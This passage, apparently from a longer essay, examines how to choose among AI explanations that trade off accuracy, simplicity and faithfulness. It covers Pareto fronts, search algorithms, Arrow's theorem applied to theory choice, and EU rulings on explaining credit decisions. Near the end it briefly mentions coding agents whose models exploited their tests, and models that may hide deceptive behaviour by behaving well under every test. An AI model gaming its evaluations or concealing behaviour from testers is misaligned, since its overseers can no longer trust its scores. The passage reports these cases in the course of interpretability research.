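To state the problem, an engineer needs a set of candidate explanations and a score for each criterion, f₁ to fₖ. If lower scores are better, an explanation e *dominates* another explanation e′ when

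fᵢ(e) ≤ fᵢ(e′) for every criterion i, and fᵢ(e) < fᵢ(e′) for at least one.

The answer is the Pareto front, which contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates.

Suppose an engineer at the invented bank has four rule lists that imitate its model. A list's error is the share of applicants for whom it gives the wrong decision.

| Rule list | Rules | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% |
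| B | 5 | 15% |
| C | 7 | 5% |
| D | 6 | 16% |

List B dominates D because it has one fewer rule and makes fewer mistakes. No other list dominates A, B or C, so those three make up the front.

The front depends on which candidates the engineer has found. A new list with four rules and an error of 14% would remove B from it. The front also tends to grow with the number of criteria. If 1,000 candidates had random, unrelated scores, the front would contain about 7 of them on average with two criteria, 29 with three and 76 with four. Narrowing 1,000 explanations to 76 may not make a reader's choice much easier.

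### What weighted sums miss

Scalarisation avoids the front by turning the criteria into one score, usually a weighted sum:

score = error + λ × rules

Here λ is the number of percentage points of error that the engineer would accept to save one rule. List A scores 20 + 2λ, B scores 15 + 5λ and C scores 5 + 7λ. B beats A only if λ is below 5/3, and beats C only if λ is above 5. λ cannot meet both conditions, so no weighted sum selects B, although B is Pareto-optimal. C has the lowest score when λ is below 3, and A has the lowest when λ is above 3.

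On a graph of error against number of rules, the straight line from A to C passes through an error of 11% at five rules. B also has five rules, but its error is 15%, so it lies above the line. The weighted score of any point on the line is an average of the scores of A and C, so either A or C always scores at least as well as the point at 11%, which scores better than B.

Skipping B would be right if each extra rule burdened the reader as much as the last. But a refusal letter might have room for five rules and not for seven. The engineer could then limit the list to five rules and choose the one with the lowest error. Only A and B qualify, and B has the lower error. The engineer can select any point on the front this way by setting the limit to that point's number of rules.

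Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, warn that merging the criteria into one score generally excludes some Pareto-optimal explanations. Any fixed score does this because it picks one winner, but some kinds of score can never pick certain Pareto-optimal explanations, whatever the weights. To avoid this, the engineer could divide each list's rules by 5 and its error by 15, and score the list by the larger result. B would then win with the lowest score, 1, against 1.2 for D, 1.33 for A and 1.4 for C. However, the engineer has to know roughly what the reader wants before choosing the 5 and the 15.

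### Watson and Floridi's explanation game

Watson and Floridi define accuracy, simplicity and relevance through a game between two players. Alice wants to understand one output of a model. Bob can query the model as often as he likes, and his job is to help her.

1. Alice chooses a foil and the terms in which she wants the explanation. If a program has misread a handwritten 1 as a 7, she might ask about lines and curves instead of pixels. "It has no closed loops" would explain why the program did not answer 8, but her foil is 1. She also lists her possible actions, the reasons she suspects, how probable she thinks each reason is, and how much she values each outcome.
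2. Bob translates the model's inputs into her terms, queries the model, and fits a simpler model to the results.
3. Alice asks what Bob's model would predict if various things were different, until she can predict its answers herself.
4. She updates her beliefs and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Bob's error in predicting the original model measures inaccuracy. Alice's error in predicting Bob's model measures complexity, so a list of ten rules counts as simple if Alice finds it easy to apply. Relevance is the expected utility of Alice's best action. Bob's and Alice's errors can also combine. If Bob's model is wrong about 10% of loan decisions and Alice mispredicts Bob's model on 10%, she could be wrong about anywhere from 0% to 20% of the bank's decisions, depending on how many of her mistakes cancel out his.

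No existing method implements all of Watson and Floridi's explanation game. They criticize LIME and SHAP for not even letting users choose a foil, the alternative outcome to compare with their own, because both methods compare the user's output with the average one. For example, someone with an average credit score could not ask why it wasn't above average.

They give three conditions under which the players are almost certain to reach a Pareto front:

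- The sets of models from which Bob and Alice choose have a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the models in a set can classify in every possible way. Rules of the form "refuse everyone below a certain income" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can refuse the richer of two applicants and approve the poorer. If Bob could write a separate rule for every applicant, the dimension would be infinite.
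- Every what-if question has a unique answer that the players can work out. This can fail if Alice asks about race and the model uses only postcodes, because Bob then has to estimate how the two are related from outside data.
- Alice updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem and maximises her expected utility.

The game takes polynomial time if each of its steps does, but Bob's translation may not. With 40 features, trying every subset would require about a trillion translations.

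The guarantee also covers only one point on the front per round, because Bob fits the most accurate model of whatever type he has chosen. To find others, he would have to play again with different types, such as lists of at most two rules and then of at most five, which amounts to setting limits. The guarantee doesn't ensure that any explanation on the front will be accurate and simple enough for Alice, either.

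To play the game, Alice has to put numbers on her beliefs and preferences, which is demanding. Watson and Floridi reply that "Alice" can be a team of people and machines, and that she can revise her inputs between rounds.

### The bad bank and the value of good news

Watson and Floridi test their measure of relevance on the example of a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. The bank has refused Alice, a poor black woman, and Bob can explain the refusal by her wealth or by her race. Both explanations are wrong in 25% of cases, and Alice can predict both perfectly, so they tie on accuracy and simplicity.

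Alice is deciding whether to sue. Suing is worth 5 to her if the reason was her race and −1 if it was her wealth, while not suing is worth 0 either way. She initially gives each reason a probability of 0.5, and hearing an explanation raises the probability of that reason to 0.9. The expected utility of suing is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4 after the wealth explanation and 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4 after the race explanation. Her best action is not to sue in the first case, which is worth 0, and to sue in the second, which is worth 4.4, so Watson and Floridi conclude that the race explanation dominates.

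The comparison looks different with a column for what Alice would have done if Bob had told her nothing.

| | No explanation | Wealth explanation | Race explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of suing | 2 | −0.4 | 4.4 |
| Alice's best action | sue | don't sue | sue |
| Relevance in the game | not scored | 0 | 4.4 |
| Expected gain from changing her mind | none | 0.4 | 0 |
| Actual payoff, if race is grounds to sue | 5 | 0 | 5 |

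Alice would have sued anyway, so the race explanation doesn't affect her decision. It scores well because it makes her more confident of winning. Explanations that bring good news score higher on this measure, so one that wrongly reassured a patient could score higher than one that revealed a serious illness in time to treat it, because even the best treatment is a worse prospect than being healthy.

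Making accuracy a separate criterion does not solve this problem. An explanation that made Alice certain the bank had refused her because of her race would score 5 for relevance, the maximum. Even a much more accurate explanation would score lower for relevance if it left her in any doubt, so it could not dominate the first explanation.

One possible fix is to score an explanation by how much better Alice's new choice is than her old one, judged by her new beliefs. The race explanation scores zero, since she sues either way. The wealth explanation scores 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4, because she now avoids a lawsuit she expects to lose. This fix makes the problem worse, because it rates the wealth explanation, the bank's evasive answer, as more relevant than the race explanation.

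Both scores are wrong because they rely on what Alice believes, and the wealth explanation misleads her. She treats wealth and race as rival reasons, but both made a difference. The bank would have approved a white applicant with the same finances. If that is enough to win in court, suing is actually worth 5. In that case, Alice loses 5 with the wealth explanation, because it leads her not to sue, and nothing with the race explanation. Watson and Floridi are right about which explanation is better, but a score based on the actual payoff of Alice's choice would better support their verdict. Bob can calculate this score because he can query the model.

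### Searching for the whole front

Torfah and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the complete front for *decision diagrams*, which resemble decision trees except that separate branches can rejoin. Their first criterion is the share of sampled inputs on which a diagram agrees with the original model. Their second, explainability, is a weighted sum of points for small size and for using conditions that the user prefers, so the front might omit some good diagrams for someone who cares about size and conditions separately.

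The algorithm expresses the search as a set of logical constraints, some compulsory and others worth points. A solution must be a valid diagram, and it earns points for each sampled input it gets right, each node it leaves unused and each preferred condition. A solver then finds the solution with the most points. Like any method that maximizes a weighted sum, a single search can miss some of the best trade-offs, so the algorithm searches again on either side of each solution it finds.

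In the bank example, C has the lowest score of the four rule lists when λ = 1. Among lists with fewer than seven rules, B has the lowest score, at 20 against 22 for both A and D. Only A has fewer than five rules. Between B and C, the algorithm finds D but discards it because its error is no lower than B's.

Torfah and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns one diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores if the set of possible diagrams is finite. They also prove that, for any overall score that rises whenever either criterion improves, the Pareto front includes a best option. A user with such preferences therefore only needs to consider diagrams on the front.

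These proofs cover only the sampled inputs. To extend the result to new inputs, Torfah and colleagues calculated that they needed 333 samples for a program that decides when an aeroplane can trust its camera while taxiing. That calculation assumes that some diagram in the set matches the program exactly, which is doubtful because the most accurate diagram they show for the aeroplane agreed with the program on only 94% of samples. Without this assumption, their formula gives about 14,000 samples, and each added sample makes the puzzle larger.

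They tested the algorithm on the aeroplane program and on neural networks that predict loan decisions and whether a theorem prover can solve a problem. The fronts had between three and seven points. For the aeroplane, one diagram had an accuracy of 94% and an explainability of 0.71, while another had 90% and 0.89. Many users would give up four percentage points of accuracy for that gain in explainability. Equal weights would also have favoured the second diagram, but the user would not have seen how little accuracy was lost by choosing it.

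The exact search becomes slow as the number of features grows, so Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) accept a weaker guarantee in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*. Their method first builds decision trees piece by piece, completing them at random and spending more time on the promising ones. For each of the best trees, a solver then looks for another that dominates it within a fixed window, such as two points of accuracy and five of explainability. If the solver finds one, the method switches to that tree and repeats the check. If not, the tree is *locally Pareto-optimal*.

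The solver would reject list D with a window of one rule and one percentage point, because B falls just inside it. With a window of half a point, D could pass if the first stage had missed B.

The exact method finished within 20 minutes on two of the four problems that Joshi and colleagues discuss in most detail. On those two, the first stage of the new method alone found 8 of the 12 Pareto-optimal points. On the other two, the exact method returned nothing in that time, while the new method returned at least four trees for each and confirmed two of them as locally optimal. This is useful progress, although all the trees had fewer than six internal nodes.

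Some of the improvements are too small to matter. On the aeroplane problem, the solver replaced a tree that was 91.6% accurate with an equally explainable one that was 91.8% accurate. The sample contained about 435 inputs, so the second tree was correct on one more input. A fresh sample could easily reverse their ranking.

### Counterfactuals, and how to compare fronts

In 2020 Susanne Dandl and colleagues applied multi-objective search to counterfactuals. They looked for altered cases that would get the desired output, stay close to the original, change few features and resemble real data. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. Such a search can give good results but is not guaranteed to find the true Pareto front.

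De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, use three criteria for counterfactuals: the average change to the numerical features, the largest single change, and the number of features changed. They treat resemblance to real data as a constraint, and reject any counterfactual that an outlier detector flags.

The method has to apply this limit during the search instead of removing unusual counterfactuals from a finished front. If list B were unusable, deleting it from the front would leave A and C. The correct front would also include D, which only B dominated.

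P2CE tries changes from a grid of allowed values, one feature at a time, and abandons a line of search when no further change could lead to approval. To check this quickly, it estimates the highest reachable output by adding up the largest SHAP value that each remaining feature has in the data. This estimate can be too low when features work together. For example, the lender requires both a job and a guarantor. Suppose half of all applicants have a job and, independently, half have a guarantor. For an applicant with neither, once the search has added a job, the estimate is at most 0.75, although adding a guarantor would raise the output to 1. If approval required 0.8, P2CE would abandon this line of search without trying the guarantor. De Oliveira and colleagues expect such errors to be small when few features change, but acknowledge that they can misdirect the search. The guarantee of Pareto-optimality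 is therefore only approximate, and it covers only the values in the grid.

To compare fronts from different methods, researchers often use *hypervolume*, the size of the region that a front dominates, up to a chosen worst point. Suppose the worst point for the bank's rule lists is ten rules and an error of 30%. Between two and five rules, the lowest available error is 20%, 10 points below the worst, so this strip has an area of 3 × 10 = 30. The strip from five to seven rules adds 2 × 15 = 30, and the strip from seven to ten adds 3 × 25 = 75. The total is 135 out of a possible 300, or 0.45. Without B the area would be 125, and adding D makes no difference.

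Hypervolume depends on which worst point is chosen. List A alone has an area of 80 and C alone has 75, so A looks slightly better. If the worst point had 20 rules instead of 10, A would have 180 and C would have 325. Choosing the worst point therefore also weights the criteria, but less visibly than choosing λ does.

De Oliveira and colleagues compared P2CE with DiCE, a popular method that generates varied counterfactuals, and with MAPOCAM, an earlier Pareto method that does not check for unusual cases. The table gives their results for neural networks, averaged over 50 people per dataset. Each cell contains the hypervolume, the share of counterfactuals that a second outlier detector flagged, and the time taken.

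| Dataset | MAPOCAM | P2CE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.45, 14%, 50 s | 0.44, 5%, 9 s | 0.24, 20%, 0.2 s |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.41, 11%, 119 s | 0.39, 1%, 0.8 s | 0.27, 93%, 0.3 s |
| US incomes | 0.42, 58%, 6 s | 0.40, 11%, 2 s | 0.27, 87%, 0.2 s |

MAPOCAM has the highest hypervolume in every row partly because it can count counterfactuals that hardly anyone could achieve, so its small lead is no reason to prefer it.

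A counterfactual can also resemble real data without being useful, because a front reflects only the criteria that someone chose to include. In one example, the model predicted a low income for an unmarried person without a degree who worked 30 hours a week. Two of DiCE's four suggestions involved working 97 hours a week. P2CE's three suggestions were more realistic, but all involved getting married.

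### Optimising parts of a model, or the model itself

*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (Allana, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) uses a Pareto front as one step in explaining the output of a *random forest*, a model in which many decision trees vote. The method keeps the trees that voted with the majority, then selects those that are Pareto-optimal on four criteria: the tree's accuracy, and the coverage, correctness and length of the rule it applied to the case being explained. It merges the conditions from the selected trees into one rule, keeping the loosest threshold when trees set different ones for the same feature. In an invented example with three trees, the resulting explanation is that a customer will not default because she is female, has paid on time for three months and had a small bill two months ago.

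The guarantee covers the selected trees but not the merged rule, which was never one of the candidates. Merging can undo what the selection achieved. For example, if three short rules each apply to half of all customers, independently of one another, merging them produces a long rule that applies to only an eighth of customers. Larger forests also tend to have more trees on the front, which makes the merged rule even longer.

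In tests on four datasets, the merged rules were correct for 66% to 82% of the cases they covered when the forest had ten trees, but for only 39% to 79% when it had 100 or 1,000. The rules covered 1% to 15% of cases on three datasets and 20% to 45% on the fourth, which describes credit card customers. The forests used random splits to protect the privacy of people in the training data, and they were about 78% accurate on the credit card data. Predicting that no customer will default would be about as accurate, so a convincing explanation of such a forest would be of little use to a bank.

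Training can also target accuracy and interpretability at the same time. Fouladi and Rahmani (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, add a second loss that rises when the importance of the model's features departs from an order supplied by an expert or a larger "teacher" model. Each loss has a *gradient*, the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way.

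The two gradients can conflict. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are (2, 0) for the prediction error and (−1, 1) for the interpretability loss. Their average is (0.5, 0.5). A small step against this average reduces the error but leaves the interpretability loss almost unchanged, because −1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0. Fouladi and Rahmani remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other before averaging. This leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 1). A small step against this new average reduces both losses.

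They prove that training with this rule converges to a *Pareto-stationary* point, where no small step improves both losses. This is weaker than Pareto-optimality, because a very different set of weights might still be better on both.

Their one experiment trained a linear model with ten features on artificial data. Compared with ordinary training, the new method cut the average squared error from 1,004 to 292, while the interpretability loss rose from 0.0004 to 0.0005. Fouladi and Rahmani think ordinary training had settled in a poor minimum and the order of importance guided the new method to a better one, but the squared error of a linear model has no poor minima. More likely, ordinary training had not finished, in which case running it for longer would have reduced the error without the second loss.

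## Choosing one explanation when the criteria disagree

A Pareto front lets an engineer discard the dominated explanations, but somebody still has to choose one of the rest. Scientists face a similar problem when choosing between theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn named five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that these criteria guide the choice but don't determine it.

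Choosing one explanation is difficult partly because each criterion is imprecise. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the planets' general motions and Ptolemy needed two, but predicting where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work with either theory. Whether Copernicus's theory was simpler therefore depended on what an astronomer meant by "simple". AI explanations raise the same difficulty, since naming a recurring combination of conditions can make a set of rules shorter but slower to use.

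The other reason is that the criteria conflict. The accepted physics of the time required a stationary earth, so consistency favoured Ptolemy, while simplicity in one sense favoured Copernicus. On Kuhn's view, two astronomers could agree about all this and still rationally choose different theories because they weighed the criteria differently.

### When criteria take the place of voters

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, raised the possibility that there is no acceptable way to combine the criteria. He treated each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting.

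Suppose a lender has three rule lists that explain its model's decisions.

| | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules (simplicity) | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Applicants covered (generality) | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Right for those covered (faithfulness) | 95% | 80% | 98% |

From best to worst, the lists rank A, B, C on simplicity; B, C, A on generality; and C, A, B on faithfulness. A is better than B on simplicity and faithfulness, B is better than C on simplicity and generality, and C is better than A on generality and faithfulness. Whichever list the lender picks, another is better on two of the three criteria.

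Arrow's theorem shows that replacing majority voting with a cleverer method would not solve the problem. He proposed four conditions, which Okasha adapts to theories:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method produces an overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the separate criteria.
- *Weak Pareto*: an option that is better on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two options depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.
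- *Non-dictatorship*: no single criterion always decides which of two options ranks higher whenever they differ on it.

If there are at least three options, no method that uses only rankings can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking. The lender could instead give each explanation 2 points for every first place, 1 for every second and 0 for every third, which produces a three-way tie at 3 points. But this method breaks the independence condition. If C covered only 35% of applicants, A would move up to second place on generality and beat B by 4 points to 3, although nothing about A or B had changed.

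Okasha stresses how far this is from Kuhn's position. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable methods and no neutral way to choose among them, whereas Arrow's theorem implies that no method is acceptable.

### Ways around the theorem

A vote can settle a choice between two options, so the theorem does not apply to some scientific disputes. Voting is little help on a Pareto front, though. With two criteria, ranking the explanations by faithfulness reverses their ranking by simplicity, so every vote is a tie, and the lender has to consider how much the explanations differ on each criterion.

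The economist Amartya Sen showed that using this kind of information can avoid Arrow's result. Okasha explains that the scores have to be comparable across criteria, not just measured more finely within each one. It makes little sense to ask whether a theory is more accurate than it is simple. But if each criterion has a natural zero and no negative scores, people can compare a 10% loss of scope with a 15% gain in accuracy, which is enough to avoid Arrow's result. Many XAI measures meet these conditions, including coverage, agreement with the model and number of rules. Readers' satisfaction ratings probably do not, since a rating of 4 need not mean twice as much satisfaction as a rating of 2.

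The lender could therefore use this score:

score = coverage × correctness ÷ number of rules

List A scores highest with 0.19, against 0.14 for B and 0.08 for C. But dividing by the square root of the number of rules would also meet Sen's versions of the conditions, and then B scores highest with 0.32, against 0.27 for A and 0.23 for C. Okasha acknowledges that avoiding Arrow's problem this way tends to bring back Kuhn's.

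A clear aim can sometimes settle which formula to use. Okasha's example is the *Akaike criterion*, which statisticians use to choose between curves fitted to noisy data. It subtracts the number of adjustable parameters from the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the data. If a straight line with two parameters scores −20 − 2 = −22 and a parabola with three scores −19.5 − 3 = −22.5, the line is the better choice because its score is higher. Statisticians derived the penalty of one unit per parameter from the aim of predicting new data. Minimum description length similarly follows from the aim of storing a model's decisions compactly, but nobody has derived a penalty for each rule in an explanation from the aims of a refused loan applicant.

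Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objects to Arrow's first condition instead. Unlike its fit to the data, a theory's simplicity depends only on the theory itself, so a method for choosing between given theories has to handle only one simplicity ranking. In Morreau's toy model of science, with seven theories and two criteria, the condition requires an answer for more than 2 billion pairs of rankings, but at most 511 of them can occur.

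The objection also applies to the lender, since A has fewer rules than B whatever the model does. But the cycle remains, because it needs only the lists' actual order of simplicity.

Okasha (2015), replying in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted the criticism but noted that a weaker condition might lead to a similar impossibility. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for two criteria without ties, one of which has a fixed order. Acceptable methods exist in that case, but any three theories include at least one pair that a single criterion always decides. Morreau also proved that, if the options are varied enough, no ranking-based method can treat every pair by the same standard while meeting the Pareto and non-dictatorship conditions. A company that wants one ranking-based method for explanations of all its models could well run into this limit.

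Grades are a compromise between rankings and numbers. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion, for example from "poor" to "excellent", and compare the theories' median grades. If list A is excellent for simplicity, very good for faithfulness and poor for generality, its median is "very good". Exaggerating a grade that is already above the median doesn't change the median, which would be an advantage if a company graded its own explanations.

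For AI explanations, however, the median can hide an explanation's worst fault. The rule "everyone is refused" is as short and general as a rule can be, so its median grade would be "excellent" however often it was wrong. Boyer-Kassem does mention ranking theories by accuracy first and using the other criteria only to break ties.

### Rules for choosing from a front

Weights for the criteria are easy to state and to criticise. But a weighted sum can never select some Pareto-optimal explanations, and it lets a large enough advantage on one criterion make up for any fault on another. If a lender treats one fewer rule as equal to two percentage points of correctness, a one-rule list that is right 80% of the time scores the same as a ten-rule list that is right 98% of the time.

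Minimum thresholds prevent this. If the lender requires 95% correctness, lists A and C qualify, and it can then choose C for its coverage or A for its brevity. A small change in the threshold can matter a lot, since only C would pass at 96%. None of the lists would pass at 99%, which would show the lender that it had no acceptable explanation. A weighted sum could hide this because it always produces a winner.

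With a strict order of criteria, the lender would compare faithfulness first and use the others only to break ties, so it would choose C. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. Okasha sees two problems with putting accuracy first in science. Someone still has to order the remaining criteria, and a theory that fits noisy data best may be fitting the noise.

The lender could treat small differences in correctness as ties, but that can bring the cycle back. Suppose a nine-rule list is right 98.0% of the time, a seven-rule list 97.7% and a five-rule list 97.4%, and differences of up to half a percentage point count as ties. The seven-rule list then beats the nine-rule list, and the five-rule list beats the seven-rule list, because the shorter list wins a tie. But the nine-rule list beats the five-rule list on correctness, since they differ by 0.6 points.

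Letting readers explore the front avoids fixing any of this in advance. This works better for an engineer who has time to compare seven decision diagrams than for a loan applicant who receives a single refusal letter. Readers can see how long an explanation is but not how often it is wrong, so it would make sense for the lender to check faithfulness first and then let readers choose how much detail they want from the explanations that pass.

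### Faithfulness as a condition

The strongest reason to require faithfulness is that the people who choose an explanation are often not the people it misleads. If a bank is allowed to sacrifice faithfulness for brevity, it avoids writing a longer letter, but the applicant may pay off the wrong debt. Miller counts truth as necessary for a good explanation, and Rudin rejects surrogates in high-stakes decisions because a surrogate must sometimes be wrong.

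Faithfulness is hard to use as a pass-or-fail condition because it usually comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a strict standard might be impossible to meet and proposed a graded one. Suzuki and Wang's proof suggests that, for a model that generates long texts, a strict condition could rule out every explanation short enough to read. A threshold of 95% is more realistic, but choosing it means deciding how much error to accept for a shorter explanation. An explanation might also pass on one standard measure of faithfulness and fail on another.

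Much of this conflict disappears if the condition applies to what an explanation claims, not to how much of the model it describes. The invented bank's counterfactual about an income of £45,000 is incomplete but meets the condition. A surrogate can meet it too, if the bank presents it as a list that agrees with the model on 90% of applicants rather than as the rule the model follows. The bank can then keep its explanation brief by leaving things out, without saying anything false.

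This works well when someone can test each claim by querying the model. It works less well for claims about a large network's mechanisms, which can pass every available test and still be false. Readers also have to notice the qualification, because an applicant who skips "on 90% of applicants" will mistake the list for the model's actual rule.

### Objections to choosing by criteria

All these methods assume that the scores measure something useful. Searching many candidates for the best scores makes measurement errors worse, because some candidates score well by luck. Suppose 100 rule lists each agree with a model on exactly 90% of all applicants. If an engineer tests each list on its own sample of 400 applicants, the highest score will typically be about 94%.

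Candidates can also score well by exploiting the test, as some of the models designed by Singh and colleagues' coding agents did. Testing with new questions can expose this, along with most lucky scores, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. To detect that, researchers have to check whether explanations with better scores help people with a task they need to do.

A criterion left off the list is hard to notice. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal mentions that a man with the same finances would have been approved, and a shorter, equally accurate one omits this. If the lender scores only brevity and accuracy, the shorter explanation dominates, and the one that reveals discrimination drops off the Pareto front before anyone has compared them. People who choose by intuition can overlook fairness too, and a published list of criteria at least lets others see that it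 is missing. A regulator could also require certain content, as Asher and colleagues propose for prejudicial factors.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a more basic objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, which they can often achieve in other ways. For example, a bank that worries about age bias can change the age on thousands of applications and count how many decisions change. This test doesn't require an explanation of the model, and an explanation that scored well on every criterion might still fail to reveal the bias. Explanations also have a poor record of improving people's decisions, and interpretability tools sometimes made an AI investigator worse at finding hidden behaviours. Both findings support her view.

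One reply is that people can measure only the problems they have thought of, whereas an explanation can alert them to others, as with the wolf classifier. Researchers looking for deception in a model have a similar difficulty, because the model may behave well in every test they devise. Krishnan's argument also applies poorly to discovery when the aim is to understand what a model has learned, because measuring something else cannot replace that understanding.

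Another reply is that some people are owed an explanation. A refused applicant may want to dispute the decision, and would not learn what to dispute from statistics showing that the model is fair on average. Even so, Krishnan's argument is a good reason to test explanations against their purpose where possible, for instance by counting how many wrong decisions applicants successfully challenge.

### A choice made by law

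The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the ruling on the refused phone contract, sets requirements that match three of the criteria. The credit agency had told the customer that it weighted certain data about her equally, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as not creditworthy, so she had in effect received an explanation of a different calculation.

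The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so the explanation has to be faithful. It also has to be concise and intelligible, which rules out both the bare algorithm and a detailed description of every step. And it has to contain relevant information, because its main purpose is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

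An explanation must meet all of these conditions, so a company cannot make up for a misleading explanation by keeping it short. The court set no numerical thresholds and did not say what should happen if no concise explanation of a model is faithful. It did say that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The invented bank could probably comply by telling the applicant which of their data it used, that they scored 50 and needed 80, and that an income of £45,000 or having no debt would have led to approval.

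The customer could not easily have checked such a letter. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores from the same calculation for comparison. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes this information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can therefore check the explanation against the actual procedure.

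Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The ruling concerned decisions made solely by automated means, whereas this right can also apply when a person makes the final decision.

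The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, left the article and its start date unchanged (Council of the European Union, 2026). But it postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then. The Act will also generally not apply to systems already in use by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its old scoring model could therefore remain outside Article 86, but the data protection law behind the court's ruling would still apply to its fully automated refusals.
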